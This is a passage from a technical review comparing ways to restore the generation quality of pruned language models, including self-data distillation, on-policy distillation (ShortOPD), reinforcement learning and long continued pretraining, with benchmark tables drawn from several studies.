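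One model gained more than the average. At a pruning ratio of 50%, the model that Salim and colleagues had calibrated on math improved from 30.9% to 40.3% on IFEval after training with Alpaca prompts, while its GSM8K score fell from 19.6% to 17.7%. The model they had calibrated on books stayed at 28.1% on IFEval after the same training. They counted degenerate answers only before recovery training, so it isn't known whether the math-calibrated model followed more instructions because it looped less.

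## Which training signal restores generation best

Most of the fine-tuning described so far used answers written by people or unrelated models, and trained the pruned model to predict one correct next token at each position. Researchers have changed both the source of the answers and the training target. The dense model or the pruned model itself can write the answers, and the pruned model can learn the dense model's probabilities for all possible next tokens instead of a single correct token.

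| Training signal | Who writes the text | What each token teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | People or another model | One correct next token |
| Self-generated responses | The dense model | One correct next token |
| Token-level distillation | Usually people or another model | The dense model's probabilities |
| On-policy distillation | The pruned model | The dense model's probabilities |
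| Reinforcement learning | The pruned model | Only a share in one score for the whole answer |

The dense model's probabilities for the next token carry more information than the single token that appears in a text. Suppose a solution could continue with "so" or "therefore", and the dense model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. Training on a text that contains "therefore" makes the pruned model assign a lower probability to "so", although "so" fits just as well, whereas the dense model's probabilities show that both words are good.

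### Letting the dense model rewrite the answers

Thangarasa, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Data Distillation for Recovering Quality in Pruned Large Language Models*, kept ordinary fine-tuning but changed the answers. The dense model sees a prompt x with the dataset's answer, and writes its own version. In math, a program checks that the new version reaches the same result. If it does, it becomes the training answer ỹ. Otherwise, ỹ is the original answer. The pruned model then trains on the usual loss:

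L = −log p(ỹ | x)

Four of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were removed, and the pruned model was then trained with LoRA on four datasets, using either the original or the rewritten answers. On GSM8K, the unpruned model scored 75.6%, and the pruned model scored 56.2% before the LoRA training.

| GSM8K score after training on | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K's training problems | 43.5% | 62.6% |
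| OpenMathInstruct (math) | 44.4% | 69.4% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 54.4% | 66.2% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 59.4% | 56.0% |

Training on the original answers made the model worse at math for three of the four datasets, including GSM8K's own training problems. Thangarasa and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, which they say happens because the answers differ from what the model would write. For example, OpenMathInstruct's solutions come from another model, Mixtral, and mix text with Python code. Rewriting the answers may therefore help partly by avoiding this harm, rather than by repairing more of the damage from pruning.

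The advantage persisted when they removed more layers. These are the GSM8K scores with OpenMathInstruct:

| Layers removed | Pruned only | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.4% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| 6 | 1.3% | 43.8% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 29.6% | 57.7% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 15.4% | 44.6% |

The paper's main result is that the model keeps 91.2% of its accuracy with six layers removed. That figure is an average over GSM8K and five multiple-choice tests, on which the pruned model had lost much less accuracy than on GSM8K.

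Some of the paper's other figures are unreliable. In its comparison of datasets, the row for the dense model gives the scores of a model that had already lost two layers. Against the real dense model, the best retention is about 94%, not the 101.8% in the table. One row of results for Mistral-7B also exactly repeats a row for Llama.

A partly repaired model can be useful even if its own answers are poor. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all at once, keeping those it would have generated itself. The small model's mistakes slow generation but don't reach the user. Thangarasa and colleagues used the pruned Llama to draft for a 70-billion-parameter model. With ten layers removed from the drafter, each round produced 1.6 tokens before training and 3.3 after, compared with 5.0 for the unpruned one. The trained drafter combined the weights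 of two repaired models, one trained on math and one on Alpaca.

### Dropping the original answers

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha and colleagues simplified the method. The dense model answers each prompt without seeing the dataset's answer, and the researchers keep all of its answers, including the incorrect ones. They call these self-generated responses.

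The researchers deleted the layers with the lowest Block Influence, about 25% of the total, from each of four models. They then trained the pruned models with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits, so the work fits on one 80 GB GPU. The table shows average retention after one training pass over about 90,000 prompts from Dolci, an instruction dataset. The writing tests are GSM8K, two sets of Python problems and XSum.

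| Retention | Multiple choice, original answers | Multiple choice, self-generated | Writing, original answers | Writing, self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.8% | 90.3% | 32.2% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.4% | 80.5% | 39.1% | 46.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 82.9% | 85.9% | 28.5% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.5% | 82.1% | 22.7% | 42.1% |

Training on self-generated responses improved writing in every model, by 8 to 31 points, but still left a large gap. Llama retained 91.4% of its multiple-choice performance with prompts from Alpaca, but no version retained more than 63.4% of its writing performance.

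Over half of Llama's gain in writing came from XSum summaries, where retention rose from 7% to 75%. On math and code alone, average retention rose from 41% to 59%. Mistral's summaries scored about 7% of the dense model's after training on either kind of answer, which lowers its average.

The results for Llama agree closely with those of Thangarasa and colleagues. The two studies chose layers differently and trained on different prompts, and only one checked the answers. Yet in both, models with eight layers removed kept 76% of their original GSM8K score (57.7%, down from 75.6%, and 60.1%, down from 79.3%).

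### Training on the kind of problem in the test

Shrestha and colleagues ran a test meant to favor recovery, because general prompts might not contain enough math and LoRA might train too few weights. They had the dense models generate eight answers to every training problem in GSM8K, then trained all the pruned models' weights on these answers for two passes.

| GSM8K | Dense model | Pruned | Best score after training | Training answers that were correct |
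|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% | 86.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | not given | 11.3% | 42.6% |

Mistral's training answers were mostly wrong, which may have held it back. Wrong answers can't explain the shortfall in Qwen and Llama.

However, brief training can restore more than these scores suggest. Llama had reached 60.1% with general prompts and QLoRA, 9 points more than in this test, which should have been easier. Mistral had also done better with general prompts, at about 18%. One possible reason is that eight answers to each of 7,500 similar problems offer too little variety. Only Qwen gained from the closer match, scoring 65.2%, compared with 51.9% when it trained on general prompts with its layers chosen by the same selection method.

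### Text the pruned model writes

Fixed answers teach a model what to write after a good beginning. In use, the pruned model has to continue from its own beginnings, including the bad ones. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the model on text it has just written. Zhang and colleagues applied it to pruned Qwen3 models, with the dense model as the teacher. Each training step has three parts:

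1. The pruned model answers a set of prompts.
2. The dense model reads each answer and calculates its own next-token probabilities at every position.
3. Training moves the pruned model's probabilities toward the dense model's.

For an answer y of N tokens to a prompt x, the loss is:

L = (1/N) Σₜ JS(P(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), Q(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

P is the dense model's distribution, Q is the pruned model's, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Unlike KL divergence, which has no upper limit, JS can't exceed log 2 (about 0.69), so one token on which the models completely disagree can't dominate the loss. To save memory, the program compares the dense model's 100 most probable tokens individually and groups all the others as one.

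Suppose the pruned model writes that 32 × 6 is 364. The dense model would give most of the probability to a 1 where the pruned model wrote the 3, so training makes the 1 more probable. At later positions, the dense model's probabilities show how to continue a text that already contains the mistake. The method needs only prompts, not reference answers or a program to check the results.

### Loops that teach almost nothing

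Zhang and colleagues mainly studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct with nine of its 36 layers removed. Most of the pruned model's answers end in repetition loops. These make poor training text because, after enough repetitions, the dense model also predicts the next one, which leaves the pruned model little to learn. The divergence between the two models averaged 0.051 on ordinary tokens but only 0.0014 inside loops. The dense model typically gave a token in a loop a probability of 99.997%, compared with 51% for an ordinary token.

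When the two models nearly agree, the gradient on a token's logit is about a quarter of the difference between their probabilities:

∂JS/∂zᵥ ≈ (Q(v) − P(v)) / 4

A difference of 0.1 gives a gradient of 0.025, while a difference of 0.001 gives only 0.00025. The useful corrections come before the loop, at the points where the dense model would have written something else.

This also makes the loss misleading. In a run with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, the loss was lowest early in training, when 55% to 75% of the answers ended in loops. It rose to its later level over about 80 steps, as the loops became less common.

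Zhang and colleagues avoid much of this waste by shortening the answers while the model is still looping. Their method, ShortOPD, tracks three running averages: r, the share of answers that end in a loop; c, the share that reach the length limit without looping; and ℓ, the average length of the usable text before any loop. These set a target H* for the length limit H:

- If r > 0.45, H* = min(H, 1.15ℓ).
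- If r < 0.20 and c > 0.10, H* = 1.25H.
- Otherwise, H* = H.

The limit then moves 30% of the way to the target, but always stays between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens:

new H = 0.7H + 0.3H*

Suppose the limit is 2,048 tokens, 60% of answers loop, and the usable text averages 800 tokens. The target is then 920, and the limit falls to about 1,710. Suppose that later the limit is 1,024, only 10% of answers loop, and 20% run out of space. The target is then 1,280, and the limit rises to about 1,100.

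In practice, the limit fell to 1,024 and later returned to 2,048, and the early phase of low loss lasted 40 to 50 steps instead of 80. Training took 8.5 hours on eight GPUs, and the model's average test score was 48.5. Training with a fixed limit of 2,048 took 11.1 hours and gave a score of 49.6, while a fixed limit of 8,192 took 35.9 hours and gave 50.2. Length control therefore saves time but doesn't improve the model, and the recovery comes from on-policy distillation itself.

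### One pass over the prompts

To compare training signals, Zhang and colleagues trained with each method for 710 steps on the same mixture of math, code and general prompts. In the table, math is the average of GSM8K and MATH-500, and code is the average of HumanEval and MBPP. GPT-5.5 scored the open-ended answers, which covered instruction following, factual questions, summarization and conversation.

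| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, nine layers removed | Math | Code | Open-ended (1–10) | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 88.8% | 77.8% | 6.7 | 75.17 |
| Pruned, no training | 1.4% | 0.0% | 1.1 | 5.71 |
| Fine-tuning on the original answers | 17.7% | 28.0% | 2.0 | 21.19 |
| Fine-tuning on dense-model answers | 22.5% | 35.6% | 2.8 | 28.60 |
| Token-level distillation on the original answers | 19.5% | 34.3% | 3.4 | 30.52 |
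| ShortOPD | 52.4% | 46.9% | 4.7 | 48.46 |

The overall average covers eight tests and multiplies each judge score by ten. Since the lowest judge score is 1, a model that failed every test would still average 5. The paper's claim that ShortOPD raises the score about ninefold therefore means little, but ShortOPD's lead over the other methods is large.

ShortOPD's lead was greatest in math, where it scored more than twice as high as any other method. Recovery on the open-ended tasks was uneven. Summaries scored 7.9, compared with 8.9 for the dense model, but answers to factual questions scored only 2.0, compared with 4.4.

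The comparison favors ShortOPD in two ways. ShortOPD trained on eight answers to each prompt, written by the pruned model, while the other methods trained on one, so it used about eight times as many answers in the same number of steps. The other methods might also have recovered more with a higher learning rate. Theirs was 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate that Shrestha and colleagues used when they trained all the weights.

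ShortOPD also led in three other Qwen3 models, by 11 to 20 points. In one of them, a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers, ShortOPD scored 55.5. Token-level distillation on answers written by the dense model, which combines the two best fixed-text signals, scored 35.1. However, the ShortOPD model had an extra 117 steps of math training.

Anyone choosing by multiple-choice scores would have picked fine-tuning on the original answers, the worst method for writing, over ShortOPD. On four such tests, the pruned Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 45.7%. Fine-tuning raised this to 74.9%, close to the dense model's 76.7%, while ShortOPD raised it to only 67.6%. Running ShortOPD after fine-tuning gave 76.8%, but Zhang and colleagues report only multiple-choice scores for this combination.

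### A smaller lead after width pruning

On-policy distillation had a smaller advantage when Zhang and colleagues narrowed the layers instead of deleting them. This removed 29.5% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's parameters.

| Width-pruned Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Math | Code | Open-ended (1–10) | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned, no training | 4.3% | 0.6% | 3.2 | 17.23 |
| Token-level distillation | 35.3% | 39.0% | 5.0 | 43.70 |
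| ShortOPD | 58.0% | 42.2% | 5.3 | 51.46 |

Almost three-quarters of ShortOPD's 8-point lead came from math. For code and open-ended writing, training on fixed answers worked almost as well. In three similar tests, which included an 8-billion-parameter model and combinations of width and depth pruning, ShortOPD led by 6 to 9 points.

One possible explanation is that the width-pruned model writes better text to begin with, so its own answers may stay closer to the fixed ones. Math solutions still give it many chances to diverge from the fixed answers.

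### Rewards for right answers

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text, but the only feedback is whether each answer was right. Zhang and colleagues used two common versions, PPO and GRPO, to train the model with nine layers removed on 29,585 math and code prompts. After PPO, the model scored zero on all four math and code tests. After GRPO, it scored 0.9% on GSM8K, 0.8% on MATH-500 and zero on the code tests. Training with ShortOPD on the same prompts gave scores of 58.7% on GSM8K and 41.5% on HumanEval.

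The main problem is that the pruned model almost never succeeds. GRPO learns by comparing several attempts at the same problem, so it has nothing to learn from when they all fail. The pruned model solved about 1.1% of GSM8K, so a group of eight attempts would include a success only 9% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better, reaching 14.8% on GSM8K with PPO, but it still scored zero on code.

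Reinforcement learning works better after another method has restored some ability. Shrestha and colleagues applied it to models they had already trained on self-generated responses. Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K retention rose from 32.9% to 41.8%, and Mistral's from 39.5% to about 61%. At Qwen's starting accuracy of 29%, eight attempts at a problem would include at least one correct answer 94% of the time, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. Mistral's score fell sharply when training continued past 1,500 steps.

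### Which prompts to train on

On-policy distillation can correct only the kinds of text the pruned model writes during training. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by leaving out one of three prompt types at a time and adding more of the other two to keep the total the same.

| Prompts | Math | Code | Open-ended (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three types | 52.4% | 46.9% | 4.7 |
| No math | 7.0% | 35.9% | 4.0 |
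| No code | 45.9% | 1.5% | 4.6 |
| No general instructions | 41.5% | 49.2% | 3.3 |

Trained without code prompts, the model could still barely program, even though the teacher was the same and the model's math had mostly recovered. Leaving out math prompts also lowered the code score by 11 points, so some of the benefit carried over between subjects.

Salim and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. No choice of prompts raised their average score by more than about one percentage point, and Alpaca did slightly better than math problems. After they removed 10% of one Llama model's width, recovery training on math problems lowered its GSM8K score from 18.7% to 15.6%. But the two studies trained their models very differently.

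| | Zhang and colleagues | Salim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Nine of 36 layers | 10% to 50% of the width |
| Teacher | The dense model | Gemma 3 12B, from another family |
| Text from the pruned model | All | About half |
| Amount of text | 250 million tokens | 1.5 million tokens |
| Training steps | 710 | Probably fewer than 60 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Salim and colleagues' models had little chance to change because they were trained on less than a hundredth of the text and at a lower learning rate. The different teacher may also matter, since training on Gemma's probabilities moves a Llama model toward Gemma's way of writing, whereas training on the dense Llama's would move it back toward its own. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which prompts would work best in a longer run with the dense model as the teacher.

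Salim and colleagues also tried distillation in the 2.5-million-token experiment where ordinary fine-tuning had changed almost nothing. Training on Gemma's probabilities for fixed text raised the average score on MMLU and ARC by only about half a percentage point and didn't improve GSM8K overall. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that richer training signals work better.

### Dense-model answers first, then the model's own

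The two best signals can also be used in sequence. In *ReCal*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed about 25% of the parameters of Qwen3-8B by deleting MLP neurons. They trained the pruned model first on the dense model's answers and then with on-policy distillation. The table shows the average score over three years of AIME problems and one test each of science, instruction-following and code. The dense model averaged 51.3%.

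| Pruning rule | Pruned | After dense-model answers | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Pruner | 6.4% | 15.3% | 18.6% |
| Minitron | 3.0% | 14.2% | 19.9% |
| FLAP | 6.6% | 22.7% | 29.2% |
| Wanda | 9.7% | 33.8% | 35.5% |
| ReCal | 24.9% | 38.2% | 38.7% |

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, training on the dense model's answers produced most of the recovery, and on-policy distillation then added between 0.5 and 6.5 points. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' results, because they applied on-policy distillation directly to the broken model, where there was more to repair. Jiang and colleagues didn't test on-policy distillation alone. Many of their models' answers still ran to the length limit after both stages.

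The first stage also accounted for most of the recovery in the pruned model's probabilities toward the dense model's. After pruning with Wanda, a fifth of the tokens in each answer accounted for about 82% of the total KL divergence. The average divergence in that fifth fell from 2.11 after pruning to 0.71 after the first stage and 0.63 after the second. But Jiang and colleagues measured this on answers the dense model had written, the kind of text the first stage trains on, so the figures may understate what the second stage repaired in the pruned model's own writing.

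The choice of neurons made a bigger difference than the second stage of training. After identical recovery, the final scores ranged from 18.6% to 38.7%. ReCal, the rule that did best, starts by pruning the model with an ordinary rule, here Wanda. It measures the KL divergence dₜ at each token of the dense model's answers, and gives the token a weight:

wₜ = dₜ / Σₛ dₛ

If three tokens have divergences of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.8, their weights are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. ReCal then rescores the dense model's neurons, counting their activity mostly at the heavily weighted tokens. This makes the neurons that matter for the most damaged predictions more likely to be kept.

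With ReCal, the model scored higher after the first stage alone (38.2%) than the Wanda model did after both (35.5%). Some of this advantage may come from the calibration text rather than the weights, because ReCal used the dense model's answers while the ordinary rules used only prompts. But when Jiang and colleagues added ReCal to four pruning rules in two models, scores on the instruction-following test fell in all eight cases.

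## What longer training adds

After one pass of on-policy distillation, the pruned Qwen3-4B-Instruct was still 27 points behind the dense model on average. To test whether the remaining gap was due to too little training, Zhang and colleagues made a second and a third pass over the same prompts, with the pruned model writing new answers each time.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, nine layers removed | One pass | Two passes | Three passes | Dense model |
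|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.7% | 70.7% | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| MATH-500 | 42.0% | 50.6% | 55.2% | 89.4% |
| HumanEval | 43.9% | 51.8% | 54.3% | 75.0% |
| MBPP | 49.8% | 56.4% | 57.2% | 80.5% |
| Summaries (1–10) | 7.9 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Factual questions (1–10) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Conversation (1–10) | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Overall average | 48.46 | 53.45 | 55.41 | 75.17 |

The second pass added 5.0 points and the third added 2.0. If gains kept shrinking at that rate, the average would level off at about 57, 18 points below the dense model. If every doubling of training added the same number of points, the third pass would have added 2.9, so the actual slowdown is slightly sharper.

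Three measurements from one training run can't establish a limit on recovery. MATH-500 and conversation were still clearly improving in the third pass. Every pass used the same prompts, so new ones might have helped more than repetition did. Factual questions are the least promising case. Their scores stayed at half the dense model's, possibly because distillation can restore a fact only if the training text touches on it.

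### From millions of tokens to billions

Other researchers had trained pruned models for far longer. *Sheared LLaMA* (Xia et al., 2023) cut Llama-2-7B to 2.7 and 1.3 billion parameters, using a method that learns which layers, heads and neurons to remove, and then trained the smaller models on about 50 billion tokens of ordinary text. This is called continued pretraining because it resumes the model's original next-token training. *Shortened LLaMA* (Kim et al., 2024) compared continued pretraining with LoRA on models with whole layers removed. Continued pretraining did much better, especially after heavy pruning.

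NVIDIA's Minitron models (2024) added distillation from the dense model, on fixed text. To halve Llama-3.1-8B, NVIDIA used about 94 billion tokens for distillation and another 100 billion for "teacher correction", which adapts the dense model to the new training text before distillation. *UniComp* (2026) estimates that the whole process took 120 to 140 hours on about 256 GPUs. That is at least 30,000 GPU-hours, compared with 68 for one pass of ShortOPD.

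Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers had judged this line of work mostly by multiple-choice tests.

### Half the layers and 94 billion tokens

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha and colleagues tested the writing of one such model, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth. NVIDIA made it by removing a single block of layers, half the total, from Llama-3.1-8B and distilling the result on the 94 billion tokens. The released model can't reliably follow instructions, so Shrestha's team first fine-tuned it on self-generated responses, as they had their own pruned models.

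It then scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, a stricter version of the MBPP programming test. The researchers reported retention of 49.2% on GSM8K and 34.3% on MBPP+. The GSM8K retention implies that the dense model scored about 49%, well below the 79.3% they measured for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Retention relative to that model would be only 30%.

The model also failed at single-token arithmetic. Accuracy fell from 58% for the dense Llama to 13% after pruning, barely better than guessing. Shrestha and colleagues report that it did not recover even after the distillation and their own fine-tune.

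The Minitron result is weak evidence about what a large training budget can do. The released model comes from before further stages of training on math and code, instructions and human preferences, after which NVIDIA reported better results. It had also lost twice as large a share of its layers as the models in the short-recovery studies. Shrestha and colleagues' own Llama, with a quarter of its layers removed, reached 51.5% on GSM8K when they trained all its weights on self-generated answers to the benchmark's training problems. They treat the Minitron result as suggestive and don't claim that recovery is impossible.

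### Starting from random weights

A developer with tens of billions of training tokens could train a small model from scratch instead of pruning a larger one. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two options in *Small LLMs*. They removed half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and trained what was left on web text. They also trained a network of the same shape from random weights. The table shows average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests.

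| Training tokens | From random weights | From the pruned Llama | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 49.8% | 61.9% | 12.1 |
| 30 billion | 55.5% | 64.1% | 8.6 |
| 250 billion | 66.0% | 68.0% | 2.0 |
| 500 billion | 67.3% | 69.2% | 1.9 |

A pruned model starts with a large advantage over an untrained network, but longer training removes most of that advantage. The pruned model did better after training on 10 billion tokens than the initially untrained network did after 50 billion (60.7%).

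The advantage also depends on how much pruning removes. Xu and colleagues pruned an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained themselves. With 50 billion tokens of training, depth pruning was 3.7 points better than random weights at a pruning ratio of 50% and 0.2 points worse at 81%. Width pruning was still 5.1 points better at 81%, so their conclusion that the benefit vanishes at such high ratios is true only of depth pruning.

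A model's perplexity just after pruning poorly predicted its perplexity after longer training. At a pruning ratio of 50%, perplexity was 364 after depth pruning and 36,762 after width pruning. After training on 50 billion tokens, the width-pruned model had slightly lower perplexity, at 9.0 compared with 9.4.

These comparisons leave out the tokens used to train the dense model, which makes sense if someone else has already trained it. Xu and colleagues also ran a comparison that included them. They had trained their own dense model on 200 billion tokens and each pruned version on 50 billion more, so they gave the untrained networks 250 billion.

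| Pruning method, 50% removed | Pruned, 200 + 50 billion tokens | Random weights, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Minitron, depth | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Minitron, width | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Sheared LLaMA | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| FLAP (width) | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 pattern | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| Wanda, 2:4 pattern | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| SparseGPT, unstructured | 67.5% | 66.3% |
| Wanda, unstructured | 68.1% | 67.2% |

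The results only partly support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that pruning keeps its advantage when it removes single weights but not when it removes larger structures. Sheared LLaMA and FLAP remove larger structures and still came out ahead, while SparseGPT fell slightly behind under the 2:4 pattern. Most of the differences are only about a point.

The pruned models were trained on ordinary text without a teacher model, so distillation might have preserved more of their lead. None of the tests required the models to write, so the results can't show whether a pruned model and one trained from scratch are equally prone to repetition or arithmetic errors.

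### Pruned models released since 2025

The strongest evidence that a pruned model can write as well as its original comes from companies that combined long distillation with reinforcement learning. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a reasoning model that NVIDIA cut from 12 billion parameters to 9 billion so that it could handle long texts on a single 22 GiB GPU. Most of its layers are either feed-forward layers or Mamba layers. Instead of using attention, Mamba layers carry information forward in a fixed-size state.

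NVIDIA removed only 6 of the 62 layers. In an early test with 6 billion tokens of distillation, the average reasoning score was 51.5% with 56 layers left, 47.4% with 54 and 44.9% with 52. NVIDIA then distilled the 56-layer model on about 60 billion tokens, narrowed its layers, and distilled it on another 76 billion. The training text was mostly instruction and reasoning data.

The later stages trained the model on preferences and rewards. They were critical for following instructions and calling software tools, but reinforcement learning lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Another 0.4 billion tokens of distillation restored the score. NVIDIA reports that the finished model is comparable to the 12-billion-parameter original on most tests. The distillation used about 0.7% as many tokens as the original's 20-trillion-token pretraining.

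Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026) give a fuller comparison in *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*. They removed a quarter of the experts from gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, taking more from the later layers. They also limited 8 of its 36 attention layers to the most recent 8,192 tokens. They trained the resulting 88-billion-parameter model on 84 billion tokens of the original model's answers to match the original's probabilities, and then used reinforcement learning on math, code and general reasoning. They kept the remaining experts and the routers frozen throughout both stages.

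| At the highest reasoning effort | gpt-oss-120B | Pruned to 88B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 91.5% | 92.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 77.8% | 75.1% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 41.7% | 40.8% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 48.8% | 42.3% |
| RULER (tasks on 128,000-token inputs) | 50.9% | 59.8% |
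| Average, including two other tests | 59.2% | 59.4% |

The averages are equal only when RULER is included. Bercovich and colleagues changed how the pruned model encodes the positions of tokens in long texts, and they note that the same change might help the original too. Without RULER, the pruned model averages 59.4% and the original 60.4%, so the pruned model still retains 98% of the original's average.

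At the lowest reasoning effort, the pruned model scored 5 points higher than the original but wrote 28% more tokens per answer. Some of its gains may be new learning, because the original didn't receive the extra reinforcement learning. The scores also reflect both distillation and reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear how much distillation restored by itself.

Reinforcement learning also changed how much the model wrote. After distillation, answers at the highest effort averaged 15,600 tokens, compared with 13,100 for the original. Training only on high-effort problems raised this to 21,600, and training on a mixture of efforts lowered it to 10,000. Bercovich and colleagues averaged the weights of the two versions, which brought the answer length to 14,300 tokens.

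### Pruning in steps

Several developers now alternate between pruning and distillation instead of doing all the pruning at once. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes using this method to make a family of progressively smaller models from Mistral Small 3.1. For the Korean-English model in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), the developers pruned twice and used both the original and the intermediate model as teachers in the second round. They argue that a student much smaller than its teacher often fails to learn from it in one step.

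Pruning a model in several rounds can give better results than pruning it all at once, even without more training. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) cut an 8-billion-parameter model to 3.5 billion parameters, using 0.3 billion training tokens in total. Spreading the cuts over several rounds raised the average score by up to 6.9 points over a single cut. A poor result may therefore reflect the pruning schedule as much as the number of training tokens.

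### The budgets side by side

In these studies, training after pruning ranges from less than a million tokens to more than a trillion. The table gives the training each model received and, where possible, how well it wrote afterwards.

| Study | What it removed | Training tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha, on Laguna-S-2.1 | Three-quarters of the experts | About 0.3 million, used 25 times | Closed a quarter of the gap in code |
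| Salim and colleagues | 10–50% of the width | 1.5 million | Average score rose by at most 1 point |
| Zhang and colleagues, one pass | A quarter of the layers | 250 million | Kept 64.5% of the writing average |
| Zhang and colleagues, three passes | A quarter of the layers | Roughly 750 million | Kept 73.7% of the writing average |
| Sheared LLaMA | 60–80% of the parameters | 50 billion | Mostly multiple-choice tests |
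| Bercovich and colleagues | A quarter of the experts | 84 billion, then reinforcement learning | Matched the original's average |
| Minitron-4B-Depth | Half the layers | 94 billion, then a short fine-tune | Kept 49.2% on GSM8K |
| *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2*, reasoning model | About a quarter of the parameters | 136 billion, plus reinforcement learning | Comparable to the original on most tests |
| *Let the Data Decide* (2026) | Three successive cuts | 1.4 trillion | Made a cheap model for other experiments |

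Across these studies, more training tokens don't reliably go with better writing, because the studies differ in too many other ways. Zhang and colleagues' model kept 83% of its GSM8K score after three passes, while Minitron-4B-Depth kept 49% after training on more than a hundred times as much text. But Minitron had lost half its layers, compared with a quarter for Zhang and colleagues' model, and it was trained on fixed text instead of its own answers.

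The two models that roughly match their originals had lost only about a quarter of their parameters or experts, and both received reinforcement learning as well as long distillation. None of these studies measured the same pruned model's writing after both hundreds of millions and tens of billions of tokens of training. Xu and colleagues came closest, with budgets from 10 to 500 billion tokens, but measured only perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy.
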